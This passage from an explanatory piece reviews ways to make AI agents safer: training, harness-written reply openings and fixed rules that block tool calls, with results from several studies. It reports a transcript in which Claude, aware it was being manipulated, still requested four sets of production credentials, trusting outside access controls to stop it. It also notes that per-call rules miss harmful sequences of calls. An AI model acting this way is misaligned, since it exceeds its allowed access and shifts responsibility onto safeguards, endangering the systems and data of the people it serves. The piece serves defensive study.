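Such training is harder to check than a prompt. A developer can read a tool description in a minute but can't spot a tendency by reading a model's billions of weights, and even the training data may not reveal it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on synthetic agent recordings that included harmful actions, and found that removing those actions from the recordings didn't remove the resulting misbehaviour. The rest of the data apparently carried the tendency in some less visible form.

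The main advantage of trained behaviour is that it persists when somebody edits the prompt, but it may not survive further training. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned to refuse some requests, and training on a set of harmless recordings undid part of what they had learned. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own tools should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, with the tools switched on.

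### Changing what the harness allows

Hahm and colleagues increased refusals without changing the weights or the prompt by having the harness write the first words of each reply. Starting every reply with "I can't" made the fine-tuned Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had a language model propose 100 other openings and chose the one that best balanced refusals and success. On average, this raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points on the web tasks and 44.6 on the coding tasks, and lowered success by 1.8 points.

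Even so, the Llama coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks with this method, or 39.1% with a separate safety filter added. Users of closed models usually can't set the first words of a reply, so for these models the researchers added text to the end of the user's prompt instead. That worked for Gemini and GPT-4o mini, but the Llama web agent's refusal rate was only 14.3%, compared with 79.4% when the first words of its reply were set.

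The harness can also block a call. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a set of fixed rules that rejected forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the rules as without them, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, the rules reduced the share of attempts that leaked private data into the reply by 6 points for Claude and 31 for GLM. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) applies similar controls on the tool's side, including lists of permitted actions, checks on sensitive arguments and a log of every call.

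A model may behave as if such controls exist when they don't. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's transcripts, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was being manipulated, but concluded that the tools' own access controls would determine what the user could see. It then requested four sets of production credentials. The rules blocked the requests in that run, but the requests would have succeeded without those rules.

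Fixed rules apply regardless of what the model has learned or read, but only if someone has thought to write them. They work best where the limit is clear, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients. They are weaker against a series of calls that are each permitted but harmful in combination, because a rule that checks one call at a time can't detect the combined harm.
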